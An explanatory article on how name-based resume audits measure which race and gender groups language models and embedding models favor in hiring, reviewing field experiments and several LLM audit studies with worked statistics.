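# Which demographic groups language models favor in hiring and resume screening

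## How a name-based resume audit works

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a job application and recommend whether to interview the applicant. Researchers want to know which demographic groups, if any, the models favor when they do this. They also want to know whether any favoritism matches the preferences they infer from the same models' choices in other settings, such as whose lives to save.

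The usual way to test which groups a language model favors in hiring is a name-based audit. A researcher takes one application, changes only the applicant's name, and checks whether the model's decision changes. Apart from random variation in the model's output, any difference must come from what the name signals, which in most audits means race and gender.

### Field experiments on employers

Social scientists first applied the method to human employers. In the best-known experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented resumes in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They adapted the resumes from real ones, sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool, and usually answered each ad with two from each pool. They randomly gave one resume in each pair a name such as Lakisha Washington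 or Jamal Jones, and the other a name such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They then measured callbacks, meaning phone calls or emails inviting the applicant to an interview.

Resumes with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or about 50%. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a white-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight more years of work experience. Better credentials did not close the gap. The callback rate for white-sounding names was 8.5% on weaker resumes and 10.8% on stronger ones. For Black-sounding names, it rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

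In a much larger experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US companies through the companies' own hiring websites. They sampled up to 125 openings per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send eight applications to each opening, in pairs with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

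*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a study that repeated the design with language models in place of employers, cites the original result as a gap of 1.6 points within employers, after adjustment for employer and occupation. The main text of the original contains no such estimate. Its closest analysis, which separates the effects of firms from those of job titles, gives a mean gap of 1.96 points. Adjusting for the employer could hardly shrink the gap much, since each company received nearly equal numbers of white and Black names. The 1.6 figure may come, at a guess, from a breakdown of how race interacts with other traits, where it is the race gap for one reference applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree, clubs or pronouns on his resume. The right benchmark for the average employer in the experiment is 2.1 points. A model that favors white names by about 2 points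 roughly matches employers on that benchmark, but would appear to exceed them if 1.6 were used.

The average gap of 2.1 percentage points describes few individual companies well. Kline and colleagues estimate that the 20% of firms with the largest gaps account for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. In a follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) graded 97 of the employers and published their names.

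### The callback gap and discordant pairs

The basic measure in these experiments is the callback gap:

callback gap = 100 × (share of white-named applications advanced − share of Black-named applications advanced)

The gender version compares men and women instead. Papers subtract the groups in different orders, so a negative gap can favor either group, and it is safer to say in words which one it favors.

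Language models allow a cleaner comparison than employers do. A recruiter who received the same resume twice under two names would notice, so the field experiments had to send resumes with different contents and rely on random assignment to even out the differences. A model that handles each application in a separate session has no memory of the first copy when it processes the second. The researcher can therefore build matched pairs, identical except for the name. Suppose an audit of 200 such pairs gave these (invented) results:

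| White-named copy | Black-named copy | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90 |
| Yes | No | 12 |
| No | Yes | 6 |
| No | No | 92 |

White names received 102 yeses (51%) and Black names 96 (48%), a gap of 3 points in favor of white names. The 90 pairs in which both copies got a yes add the same amount to each rate, and the 92 in which both were rejected add nothing to either. The gap therefore comes entirely from the 18 discordant pairs, in which two identical resumes under different names received different decisions. Only the white name got a yes in 12 of these pairs and only the Black name in 6, so the gap is 100 × (12 − 6) / 200 = 3 points.

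The cancellation also explains why the same gap in points can be large or small in proportion. If the model were stricter, accepting both resumes in only 10 pairs and rejecting both in 172, the callback rates would fall to 11% and 8%. The gap would still be 3 points, but white names would receive 38% more callbacks instead of 6% more. The two field experiments differ in a similar way. Their gaps of 3.2 and 2.1 points are fairly close, but the first is 50% of the callback rate for Black names and the second is only 9%, largely because the large companies contacted a much larger share of applicants.

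Discordant pairs also help determine whether a gap could be due to chance. If names had no systematic effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either group. Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether the split differs significantly from an even one. With b pairs favoring one group and c favoring the other, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and values above about 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. A split of 12 to 6 gives 1.4, well below that threshold. A split of 120 to 60 has the same proportions but gives 19.3. This is why audits looking for gaps of one or two percentage points need thousands of pairs.

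A name can change individual decisions even when the overall gap is zero. If 40 discordant pairs favor each group, the gap is zero, although the decision changed with the name in 80 pairs. In a roughly equivalent count from Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment, 111 ads favored the white applicants, 46 favored the Black applicants and 1,166 treated the two groups equally, almost always because nobody got a callback. Some of the uneven outcomes in that experiment will reflect differences between the resumes, so only the imbalance between 111 and 46 is evidence about race.

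### Ratings, choices and rankings

Employers in these experiments either called or did not. Audits of language models ask for several kinds of answer:

- In the rating format, the model scores one candidate alone, for instance from 1 to 5, and the researcher compares average scores between groups. A yes-or-no decision about a single candidate is the simplest case, and yields a callback gap directly.
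- In the choice format, the model picks one of two candidates. An even split between the groups means no overall tilt.
- In the ranking format, the model orders several candidates side by side, and the researcher compares their average places.

A gap in ratings does not translate directly into a gap in interview rates or forced choices. A 0.1-point difference may lose many people an interview if scores cluster around the cut-off, but it has no effect on who gets one if every score is well above it. Forced choices can also magnify a slight preference. If a screener's underlying assessment is 4.01 for every woman and 4.00 for every man with the same resume, their ratings would be identical when rounded to whole numbers, but the screener would pick the woman every time it had to choose between the two.

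Comparing candidates side by side also introduces position bias, a model's tendency to favor candidates because of where they are listed. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, measured it in rankings of four job, loan or medical cases. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). The demographic effects that auditors look for are also small, so if an audit always listed the white name first, this advantage could be mistaken for racial bias.

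The standard way to control for position is to show each pair in both orders or to balance the order across the whole experiment. In their main comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each race equally often in each position. They also allowed ties, reasoning that a model forced to rank identical applications has to answer arbitrarily, which leaves position as the only systematic influence.

### What a name can and cannot signal

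Researchers choose names that people strongly associate with a group. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to pick first names far more common among one race than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race behind each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but not perceived that way by many people. Kline and colleagues chose first names for which more than 90% of the people with that name belonged to one race, and added distinctive surnames from the census. First names also indicate gender.

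A name may also convey social class. Among white girls born in Massachusetts between 1970 and 1986, 84% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 92% of those with the white female names used in the 2004 experiment. Among Black girls, the figures were 70% overall and 61% for those with the experiment's Black female names. An employer might therefore be reacting partly to a presumed class background. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that, within each race and gender group, names associated with better-educated mothers did not draw more callbacks. The correlation was negative in all four groups, though too weak to be conclusive. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences between first names within the same race and gender. Both results suggest that race is the main signal, but they concern human recruiters. A language model trained on enormous amounts of text might pick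 up class associations that a recruiter misses.

Vohra and Ravikiran point out that people also rate some names as more foreign than others. This matters most for Hispanic and Asian names, where a lower score could reflect an assumption about immigration or fluency in English. A name-based audit cannot easily separate the effect of such an assumption from a response to ethnicity itself.

A name can also be too weak a signal. Some employers may not notice it or connect it with a race, and the same could be true of a model. If the screener doesn't connect a third of the names with a race, the measured gap will be about a third smaller than the gap for applicants whose race the screener recognizes. Many Black Americans also have names that don't suggest their race, so the results apply most directly to people with distinctive names. The results may not carry over to cases where a photograph,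 dialect or explicit statement indicates race.

### Why direction has at least three parts

The direction of a gap is the group it favors. Since each name signals both race and gender, an audit has at least three directions to report: the race gap, the gender gap, and the order of the combined groups, such as Black women or white men. The third does not follow from the other two. The field experiments themselves show this:

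| Group | Callback rate, Bertrand and Mullainathan | Estimated contact rate, Kline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 9.9% | 20.8% |
| White men | 8.9% | 20.1% |
| Black men | 5.8% | 18.5% |
| Black women | 6.6% | 17.8% |

The right-hand column shows rates for the reference applicant described earlier and his female counterpart, so they are lower than the overall averages. Kline and colleagues found practically no gender gap on average, but a female name raised the contact rate by 0.7 percentage points for white applicants and lowered it by 0.7 points for Black applicants. Each of those effects is only marginally significant, but the evidence for the 1.4-point difference between them is stronger. This difference is an intersectional effect, meaning that the separate effects of race and gender don't account for it, and it leaves Black women with the lowest contact rate of the four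 groups.

Resumes with white names did better in both experiments, but the group that fared worst differed. In the older experiment it was Black men, though that ranking is uncertain because it rests on only 549 resumes with Black male names, and because the men's resumes went almost entirely to sales jobs while most of the women's went to administrative ones.

Separate averages for race and gender can hide a disadvantage for one group. Suppose a model advances 50% of white men, 50% of white women, 48% of Black men and 54% of Black women, with equal numbers in each group. On average, it favors Black candidates by 1 percentage point and women by 3. Black men still have the lowest rate, but an audit that published only the two average gaps would miss this.

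## Ranking resumes by text similarity favored white and male names

The best-known evidence that language models disadvantage Black applicants, and Black men in particular, comes from a study of embedding models rather than chatbots, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts by comparing the lists. Recruiting software can use one to cut a large pool of resumes to a shortlist before anyone reads them. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), a later audit of embedding models, points out that a bias at this stage enters the ranking before any other rule applies.

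### From resume to shortlist

The model converts the job description and each resume into lists of numbers called embeddings. Developers train these models to give similar embeddings to texts that belong together, such as a question and a page that answers it. A resume full of bookkeeping experience should therefore get an embedding similar to that of an ad for an accountant.

Next, the software scales every list to a length of 1 and scores each resume by its cosine similarity to the job description. It multiplies the first number in the resume's list (r) by the first number in the job's list (d), does the same for every other position, and adds up the results:

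similarity = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ

Finally, it sorts the resumes by score and keeps the top share, which was 10% in this audit.

A name affects the score because it is part of the resume's text. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the job's was (0.60, 0.80). A resume at (0.80, 0.60) would score 0.96. If a different name moved the same resume to (0.78, 0.63), it would score 0.97, and a cut-off between the two scores would let only the second version through. Real scores are also close together. In the audit, resumes from the advertised occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than resumes from other occupations, so a small shift can matter.

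### The audit and its results

Wilson and Caliskan tested the open models E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. They took 554 real resumes and 571 job descriptions from public datasets, covering nine occupations that included chief executives, engineers, accountants and secondary school teachers. They put one of 80 first names at the top of each resume, 20 for each combination of race and gender, followed by Williams, a surname that similar numbers of Black and white Americans have. They used another 40 white first names in a separate check described below.

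Each comparison between two groups involved 27 chi-square tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. Each test checks whether the shortlisted resumes divide evenly between the groups. If a of the N shortlisted resumes have names from one group and b from the other, the statistic is (a − b)² / N, and the threshold for significance is again about 3.84.

| Comparison | Tests favoring the first group | Tests favoring the second group | No significant difference |
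|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

Black men did worst. The models favored white men's names over Black men's in all 27 tests, and Black women's names over Black men's in 18. The preferences did not follow the makeup of the workforce. Engineering was one of the few occupations in which a model favored female names, although only 15% of engineers in the US occupational category are women.

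The overall advantage for male names is harder to interpret and less secure than the advantage for white names. Slightly more tests favored women than men among white names, and far more did among Black names. Wilson and Caliskan attribute the gender differences largely to the preference for Black women over Black men, but that preference should push the overall result toward women. The overall and within-race results can both hold because each comparison draws its top 10% from a different pool.

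### What the 85% counts

The percentages are shares of tests. A University of Washington press release, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), reported that the models favored white-associated names "85% of the time", which could easily be misread as the white candidate winning 85% of comparisons. Wilson and Caliskan's own summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), has a similar problem when it describes Black men's names as selected 0% of the time compared with white men's. Black men did make the shortlists, but in every test significantly fewer of them did than white men.

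(The race percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27, as the others do. They come close to 69, 7 and 5 out of 81, perhaps because the calculation pooled three different cut-offs.)

A statistically significant difference can be small if the sample is large. With 160 shortlisted resumes, the fewest for any job description in the audit, a split of 93 to 67 is significant. With 16,000, a split of 8,124 to 7,876 is significant. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on four commercial embedding models in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) and found significant differences for 3.66% of job postings on average. When they pooled the postings within each occupation, the figure rose to 30.68%. They attribute the increase mainly to the sensitivity of the test, since pooling enlarges the sample without necessarily changing the balance between groups.

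*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which re-analyzes the original data, is the best source for the size of the gaps. It cites an advantage of about 10% for white names when GritLM ranked accountants and auditors. It also compares white men with Black men in GritLM's shortlists of 50, dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one. The ratio averaged 0.763, equivalent to about 28 places for one group and 22 for the other. Individual shortlists ranged from perfectly even to almost entirely one group, and 55% fell below 0.8, the level that a common rule of thumb in US employment law treats as a sign of discrimination.

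Chance alone makes a shortlist uneven. If a fair coin decided each of the 50 places, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 in about 48% of shortlists. This benchmark is rough, since copies of the same resume tend to rank close together, and the ratio doesn't show which group is ahead. Still, the comparison suggests that GritLM's typical gap between white and Black men was modest, even though the same group came out ahead in all the pooled tests.

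### Shorter resumes and rarer names

Wilson and Caliskan varied two features of the documents, and both changed the race result:

| Version of the race test | Tests favoring white names | Tests favoring Black names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resumes, white names more common | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Name and job title only | 62.9% | 33.3% | 3.8% |
| Full resumes, names equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

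In the second version, Wilson and Caliskan cut each resume down to a name and an occupation, so the name made up much more of the text. They conclude that shorter resumes produce more bias. This is clearest for gender, where the share of tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85%, entirely because more tests favored women. For race, the share barely rose, and the results became less one-sided.

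The third version matters more because it tests whether the results depend on how common the names are. Some names appear far more often than others in the text used to train language models, and a model may represent a common name differently from a rare one, regardless of racial associations. Wilson and Caliskan measured how common names were by counting them in Dolma, a public collection of training text. In the main experiment, they chose white names about 5.5 times as common as the Black male names, matching the ratio of white to Black people in the US population. When they used the additional 40 white names, which were about as common as the Black male names, most tests favored Black names instead.

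Real white applicants tend to have more common names, so the main experiment may come closer to what applicants would experience. The matched names are better for isolating a model's response to race, and with them the evidence of a general preference for white names disappears.

Name frequency can't explain all of these results, however. In the published lists, the median Black female name appears about 500,000 times in Dolma and the median Black male name about 1.8 million times, yet Black women's names did better. White female names are about 20 times as common as Black female ones, a much wider gap than among men, but the racial disparity was smaller among women. Something about the Black male names seems to have lowered their scores. Race may not be the only cause, because the list includes Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which could also suggest a religion or a foreign background. Wilson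 and Caliskan report frequency-matched results only for the overall race and gender comparisons, so the 27-to-0 result for white men over Black men comes from a comparison that used white names 5.5 times as common as the Black ones.

### Why the result does not carry over to chat models

An embedding model's similarity score measures how close two texts are. The model doesn't judge whether the applicant could do the job, so developers have no such judgment to make fairer through training. A chat model takes the application and a set of instructions and writes an answer. Developers may train it against discrimination during post-training, the stage after the initial learning from text that shapes how a model answers and behaves. The two kinds of model can therefore respond to the same name in opposite ways. Gao and colleagues mostly found gaps favoring Black names when they audited chat models.

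The result doesn't hold for embedding models in general either. Wilson and Caliskan's three models all descend from the same base model, Mistral-7B, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models. Among the commercial models that Seshadri and colleagues tested, Mistral's ranked white men as the top group for 73% of job postings and white women for 5%, while Cohere's ranked white women as the top group for 48% and Black men for 4%. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) compared gendered wordings rather than names. The direction of the bias varied between models in every language except Dutch, and in English even the most lopsided results were shifts of less than one place in the ranking.

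Some of this variation may have little to do with demographics. Seshadri and colleagues found that an average of 46% of the top five resumes lost their place there after a change of name. Changes unrelated to race or gender, such as typos or different line breaks, sometimes had similarly large effects.

The 2024 audit is good evidence about the three embedding models it tested, but it is not evidence that today's chat models favor white men. It is also a reason to test any hiring product that shortlists resumes by similarity, even if the product then passes the shortlist to a chat model.

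### Whether human reviewers correct the bias

Employers often have a person check an AI system's recommendations. To test whether this helps, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 US adults to screen male candidates for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

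Participants saw the first set of candidates without any AI advice. The later sets came with simulated recommendations, some neutral and some biased. The moderate bias was based on the preferences of the same three embedding models, while the extreme version recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. For high-status jobs, the estimated chance of choosing two white candidates was:

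| AI recommendation | Chance of choosing two white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favoring white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoring the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

With moderately biased advice, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. In a University of Washington press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But most participants also followed the extreme recommendations, whose bias was very obvious. Even people who rated the advice as poor often followed it. For high-status jobs, extreme advice against white candidates lowered participants' chance of choosing two white candidates by about 45 percentage points.

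Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations. Taking the test appeared to shift their choices about 13 points away from racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates how much a recruiter would defer to such a system. The four qualified candidates had similar work histories, so even weak advice could sway the choice. The participants were online volunteers, and few of them were likely professional recruiters. The researchers also excluded about a third of the trials, some because participants chose the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations. Still, participants followed the advice whether it favored white or Black candidates, which suggests that human reviewers would pass on a model's bias in either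 direction.

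## Scoring one resume at a time favored women and split on race

The embedding models in the 2024 audit favored white men over Black men in every test. Researchers who asked chat models to score resumes one at a time got more mixed results. In two large audits of this kind, models scored women higher than men with the same qualifications. Black men scored lower than white men in one of these audits, but in the other, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored somewhat higher than white candidates.

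### An audit with 361,000 invented resumes

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) first tested GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's most popular model. They chose 20 entry-level jobs, some with many female or Black workers and some with few, and downloaded 1,250 real resumes for each. They then built about 361,000 fictional resumes by randomly combining work experience, education and skills from the real ones. They gave each resume a name suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man, and GPT-3.5 scored it from 0 to 100.

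Each resume had only one name, so the study did not compare the same resume under different names. But with about 90,000 resumes in each group, random differences in qualifications should nearly cancel out. An and colleagues also adjusted for features such as highest degree and average length of past jobs.

The table shows average scores relative to white men, with the differences between groups worked out from them:

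| | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.379 | −0.303 | +0.682 |
| White | +0.223 | 0 | +0.223 |
| Black minus white | +0.156 | −0.303 | |

Black women scored highest and Black men lowest. Each of the other three groups' scores differed significantly from white men's (p < 0.001).

The pattern held in several checks. Women scored higher in jobs with many female workers and in jobs with few, and Black men scored lower whether or not many Black people did the job. Adding a full job ad to the instructions made little difference, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. When An and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 random subsets, each a fifth of the data, the advantage for Black women exceeded 0.20 points in more than 99% of them.

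The gaps varied with the applicant's state. The advantage for women was larger, and the penalty for Black men smaller, on resumes from California and New York than on those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. An and colleagues suggest that the model may respond to a state's politics, but they call this evidence only suggestive, and the five states differ in many other ways.

### What the separate averages hide

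Women outscored men by 0.223 points among white candidates and 0.682 points among Black candidates. These gaps average about 0.45 points, which matches the 0.452 that An and colleagues report.

Black women scored 0.156 points higher than white women, but Black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men. Averaged across men and women, white candidates scored about 0.07 points higher, which is not significant at the 5% level.

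The intersectional effect is the race gap among women minus the race gap among men, or 0.156 − (−0.303) = 0.459 points. If the effect of a female name among white candidates (+0.223) and the effect of a Black name among men (−0.303) simply added together, Black women would score 0.080 points below white men. They scored 0.379 points above them, which is 0.459 more than predicted. The intersectional effect is about six times the size of the average race gap.

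The relationship holds in general. If R is the average race gap, counted as Black minus white, and I is the intersectional effect, then:

race gap among women = R + I/2

race gap among men = R − I/2

Black men therefore score lower than white men whenever I is more than twice R, even if Black candidates are ahead on average.

An and colleagues also compared white men with the other three groups combined, which scored 0.099 points higher. That figure is accurate, but combining the groups places Black men in a "minority" group that appears to benefit.

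### From score gaps to hiring chances

The small gap of 0.3 points on a 100-point scale could reflect larger losses for a few Black men, because GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five. For example, the gap would be the same if 6 in every 100 resumes lost 5 points and the other 94 kept their scores.

To estimate how much such changes would affect hiring, An and colleagues treated every candidate who scored 80 or more as hired, which was about 35% of the sample. Compared with white men, the chance of being hired was 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. If the overall rate was exactly 35%, the four rates would be roughly:

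- 36.3% for Black women
- 36.0% for white women
- 34.6% for white men
- 33.2% for Black men

The lowest rate is about 91% of the highest, so gaps of this size would pass the 80% rule of thumb. The race gap among men is smaller than the 2.1-point average gap that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers, although their gap was in contacting applicants and this one is in hiring above a cut-off.

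The hiring gaps were not proportional to the score gaps. White women scored 0.223 points higher than white men and had a 1.4-point advantage in hiring. Black women scored 0.156 points higher than white women but had only a 0.3-point advantage in hiring, presumably because fewer of the score changes behind that gap crossed the cutoff of 80.

*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary for the economics website VoxDev, estimates that such gaps could affect about 150,000 Black men, 190,000 Black women and 820,000 white women in the US, even if employers used AI only for entry-level jobs. These totals extrapolate from one model and one cut-off to a whole labor market, so they illustrate the possible scale rather than predict it.

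### Results for four more models

The version of the study that An and colleagues published in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2025 added OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3-70b. All five models scored women higher than men.

The penalty for Black men was less uniform. It appeared in "many models" according to the published abstract and in most of them according to the VoxDev summary. The summary later describes the pattern as consistent across all five, but "most" is the safer reading. The estimated hiring gaps widened from 1–2 percentage points for GPT-3.5 alone to 1–3 points for the full set, so at least one of the added models probably had a larger gap than GPT-3.5. The exact scores above, and the order from Black women down to Black men, come from GPT-3.5 and may not apply to the other models.

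### An audit with real teaching applications

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) used real applications instead of invented ones. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 that included both a resume and a recorded video interview, and transcribed the interviews with software.

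Gaebler and colleagues then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two genders. According to their supplement, they changed names, pronouns and titles such as "Ms." to fit each version, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a reference to a husband or to the applicant's ethnic background. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random, because a historically Black college or a women's college would have revealed the applicant's original race or gender.

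Each model received the job description, the resume and the interview. It wrote a short summary of the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, rated the applicant's professionalism, experience and fit from 1 to 5, then gave an overall hiring rating on the same scale. To check that the new identities were recognizable, the researchers separately prompted the models to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers usually matched the intended identity, though some of the weaker models often gave no identity.

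The audit covered 11 models: four from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and two from Mistral. On average, the models slightly favored women over men and non-white candidates over white ones. In an earlier version covering eight of the models, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the advantage for women was more consistent than the race gaps, which were smaller for Mistral's models. One Mistral model, Mixtral 8x7B, failed to give a usable rating about a quarter of the time, so its results deserve less weight.

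Gaebler and colleagues also converted the ratings into hiring rates by counting how many applicants reached each possible cut-off. The gaps were a few percentage points, roughly the same size as in the other audit, and were largest when only the top ratings counted.

### Why hiding the name may change little

Gaebler and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the unaltered applications. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating of 5 more often than white applicants. White applicants more often received at least a 4, and the groups received at least a 3 at nearly equal rates. These estimates were imprecise because there were only 801 applicants. They also mix the model's response to race with any real differences between the applicants, which is why the researchers needed the altered versions.

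Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications changed the differences between groups relatively little. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to guess race and gender from the applications, and it did about as well on the redacted files as on the originals. Work history and ways of speaking can also give clues to race and gender.

Hiding names may therefore not lead to equal hiring rates across groups. A model that shows no gap in a name-based audit could also still respond to other signs of race or gender in a real application.

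### What could explain the split on race

| | An and colleagues | Gaebler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 361,000 invented resumes | 801 real applications in eight versions each |
| Jobs | 20 entry-level jobs | Public school teaching |
| Material | Resume | Resume and interview |
| Signal of race | Name | Name |
| Signal of gender | Name | Name, pronouns and title |
| Scale | 0 to 100 | 1 to 5 |
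| Models | 5 | 11 |
| Race gap | Overall, and for women and men separately | Averaged over women and men |

Part of the conflict may come from the last row. Gaebler and colleagues estimated the effects of race and gender without a term for their combination, so they reported no separate figure for Black men. A penalty for Black men could therefore exist in both audits, hidden in the second by a larger advantage for Black women. Every application exists in a Black male and a white male version, so re-analyzing the same ratings could settle this.

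But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the average race gap slightly favored white candidates in GPT-3.5's scores in one audit and favored Black candidates in the other.

The choice of models probably isn't the main cause either. Both audits included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-3.5's gaps were about average in the eight-model version of the teaching audit. But OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, so the two teams may have tested different ones.

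Further checks by Gaebler and colleagues make several other explanations unlikely. GPT-3.5 still favored women and minority applicants when the researchers left out the interviews, dropped the written summary, or reworded the instructions. To test whether the model favored minority teachers because the Texas district is racially diverse, they replaced its name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia, but the gaps remained. The gaps also remained when the instructions told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, much as the equal-opportunity statement had made little difference in the other audit.

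The pronouns and titles in the teaching applications are also unlikely to explain the split on race. They make gender clearer, but both audits signaled race through names. The choice of names could still matter, for example if one audit's names suggested a different social class. Individual names in the teaching audit had little effect beyond the group they signaled, but the two audits' lists could still differ from each other.

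That leaves the jobs and the resumes as the most plausible causes. A model might associate Black men with unfavorable stereotypes in some entry-level jobs but not in teaching, which usually requires a degree. The invented resumes also had less personal detail and a standard format, so the name may have stood out more. The rating scale could also contribute, although a coarser scale seems more likely to hide a small gap than to reverse it. Neither team varied only the job or only the type of resume, so we can't tell which one mattered.

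Both teams suspect that post-training plays a role. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for bias. That would fit their own results, but it fits the other audit's GPT-3.5 results less well, because Black men should also have gained if developers had simply pushed the model to favor groups that face discrimination. Post-training might have changed responses to gender more than to race, or left some stereotypes about Black men intact. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after post-training, which neither audit did.

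### Other audits of scores and advice

Other resume-scoring studies also found an advantage for women. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe "reverse gender hiring bias" as a significant problem in the models they tested.

Finding out which group a model favors requires comparing the groups' scores with each other. Some researchers instead compare named resumes with a nameless copy, which can produce results that look like bias against a group but aren't. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate lower with a male or female name than with no name, while a version of Claude scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either. Because men's and women's scores moved in the same direction, looking only at the women's could give the false impression that Gemini penalized women and Claude favored them.

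Several early audits of GPT models found penalties for women or minorities. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how GPT-3.5 scored resumes under 32 names covering two genders and four racial groups, and reported biases that matched some common stereotypes.

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas de León, Haim and Nyarko, 2025; first released in 2024) tested the advice, rather than resume scores, that GPT-4 and other models gave for decisions involving a named person. Names associated with Black women consistently received the worst outcomes across 42 prompt templates. This is almost the reverse of GPT-3.5's resume scores, where Black women came first.

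The information in the prompt may account for some of the difference. Salinas de León and colleagues found that the gaps could disappear when the prompt included a number relevant to the decision. Without a typical price, for example, a model asked how much to offer for something has little besides the name to base its answer on. Descriptive details without a number didn't reliably remove the gaps and sometimes widened them. Much of the relevant information in a resume is descriptive, so a full resume won't necessarily prevent bias.

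Even audits of the same model version can produce conflicting results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, an audit of ChatGPT, describes two earlier resume studies of a single version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias. The other found neither, but it did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

Not every model favors women, either. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as a hiring screener, it favored male names by 1.9 percentage points and white names by 2.1. None of the models they tested from 2024 onward favored men.

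## Choosing between two resumes favored women in all 22 models tested

When chat models scored resumes one at a time, they usually rated women slightly higher than men. The gap looks much larger when a model has to pick one of two candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two resumes for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions, and all 22 favored women.

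### How exchanging the names isolates their effect

Rozado showed each pair of resumes twice, the second time in a fresh session with the names swapped. For example, resume A might come first, under the name Daniel, and resume B second, under the name Laura. When the pair is shown again, A has the name Laura and B has the name Daniel.

A model that considers A the better resume will pick it both times, which adds one choice to the men's total and one to the women's. So will a model that always picks whoever comes first. Differences in content and position therefore cancel out, and the totals become uneven only if the names affect the choice:

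women's share of choices = 50% + ½ × (% of pairs the woman won twice − % of pairs the man won twice)

If the share is 56.9%, the difference in parentheses must be 13.8 percentage points. The name therefore changed the outcome in about one pair in seven, or more if it sometimes helped the man.

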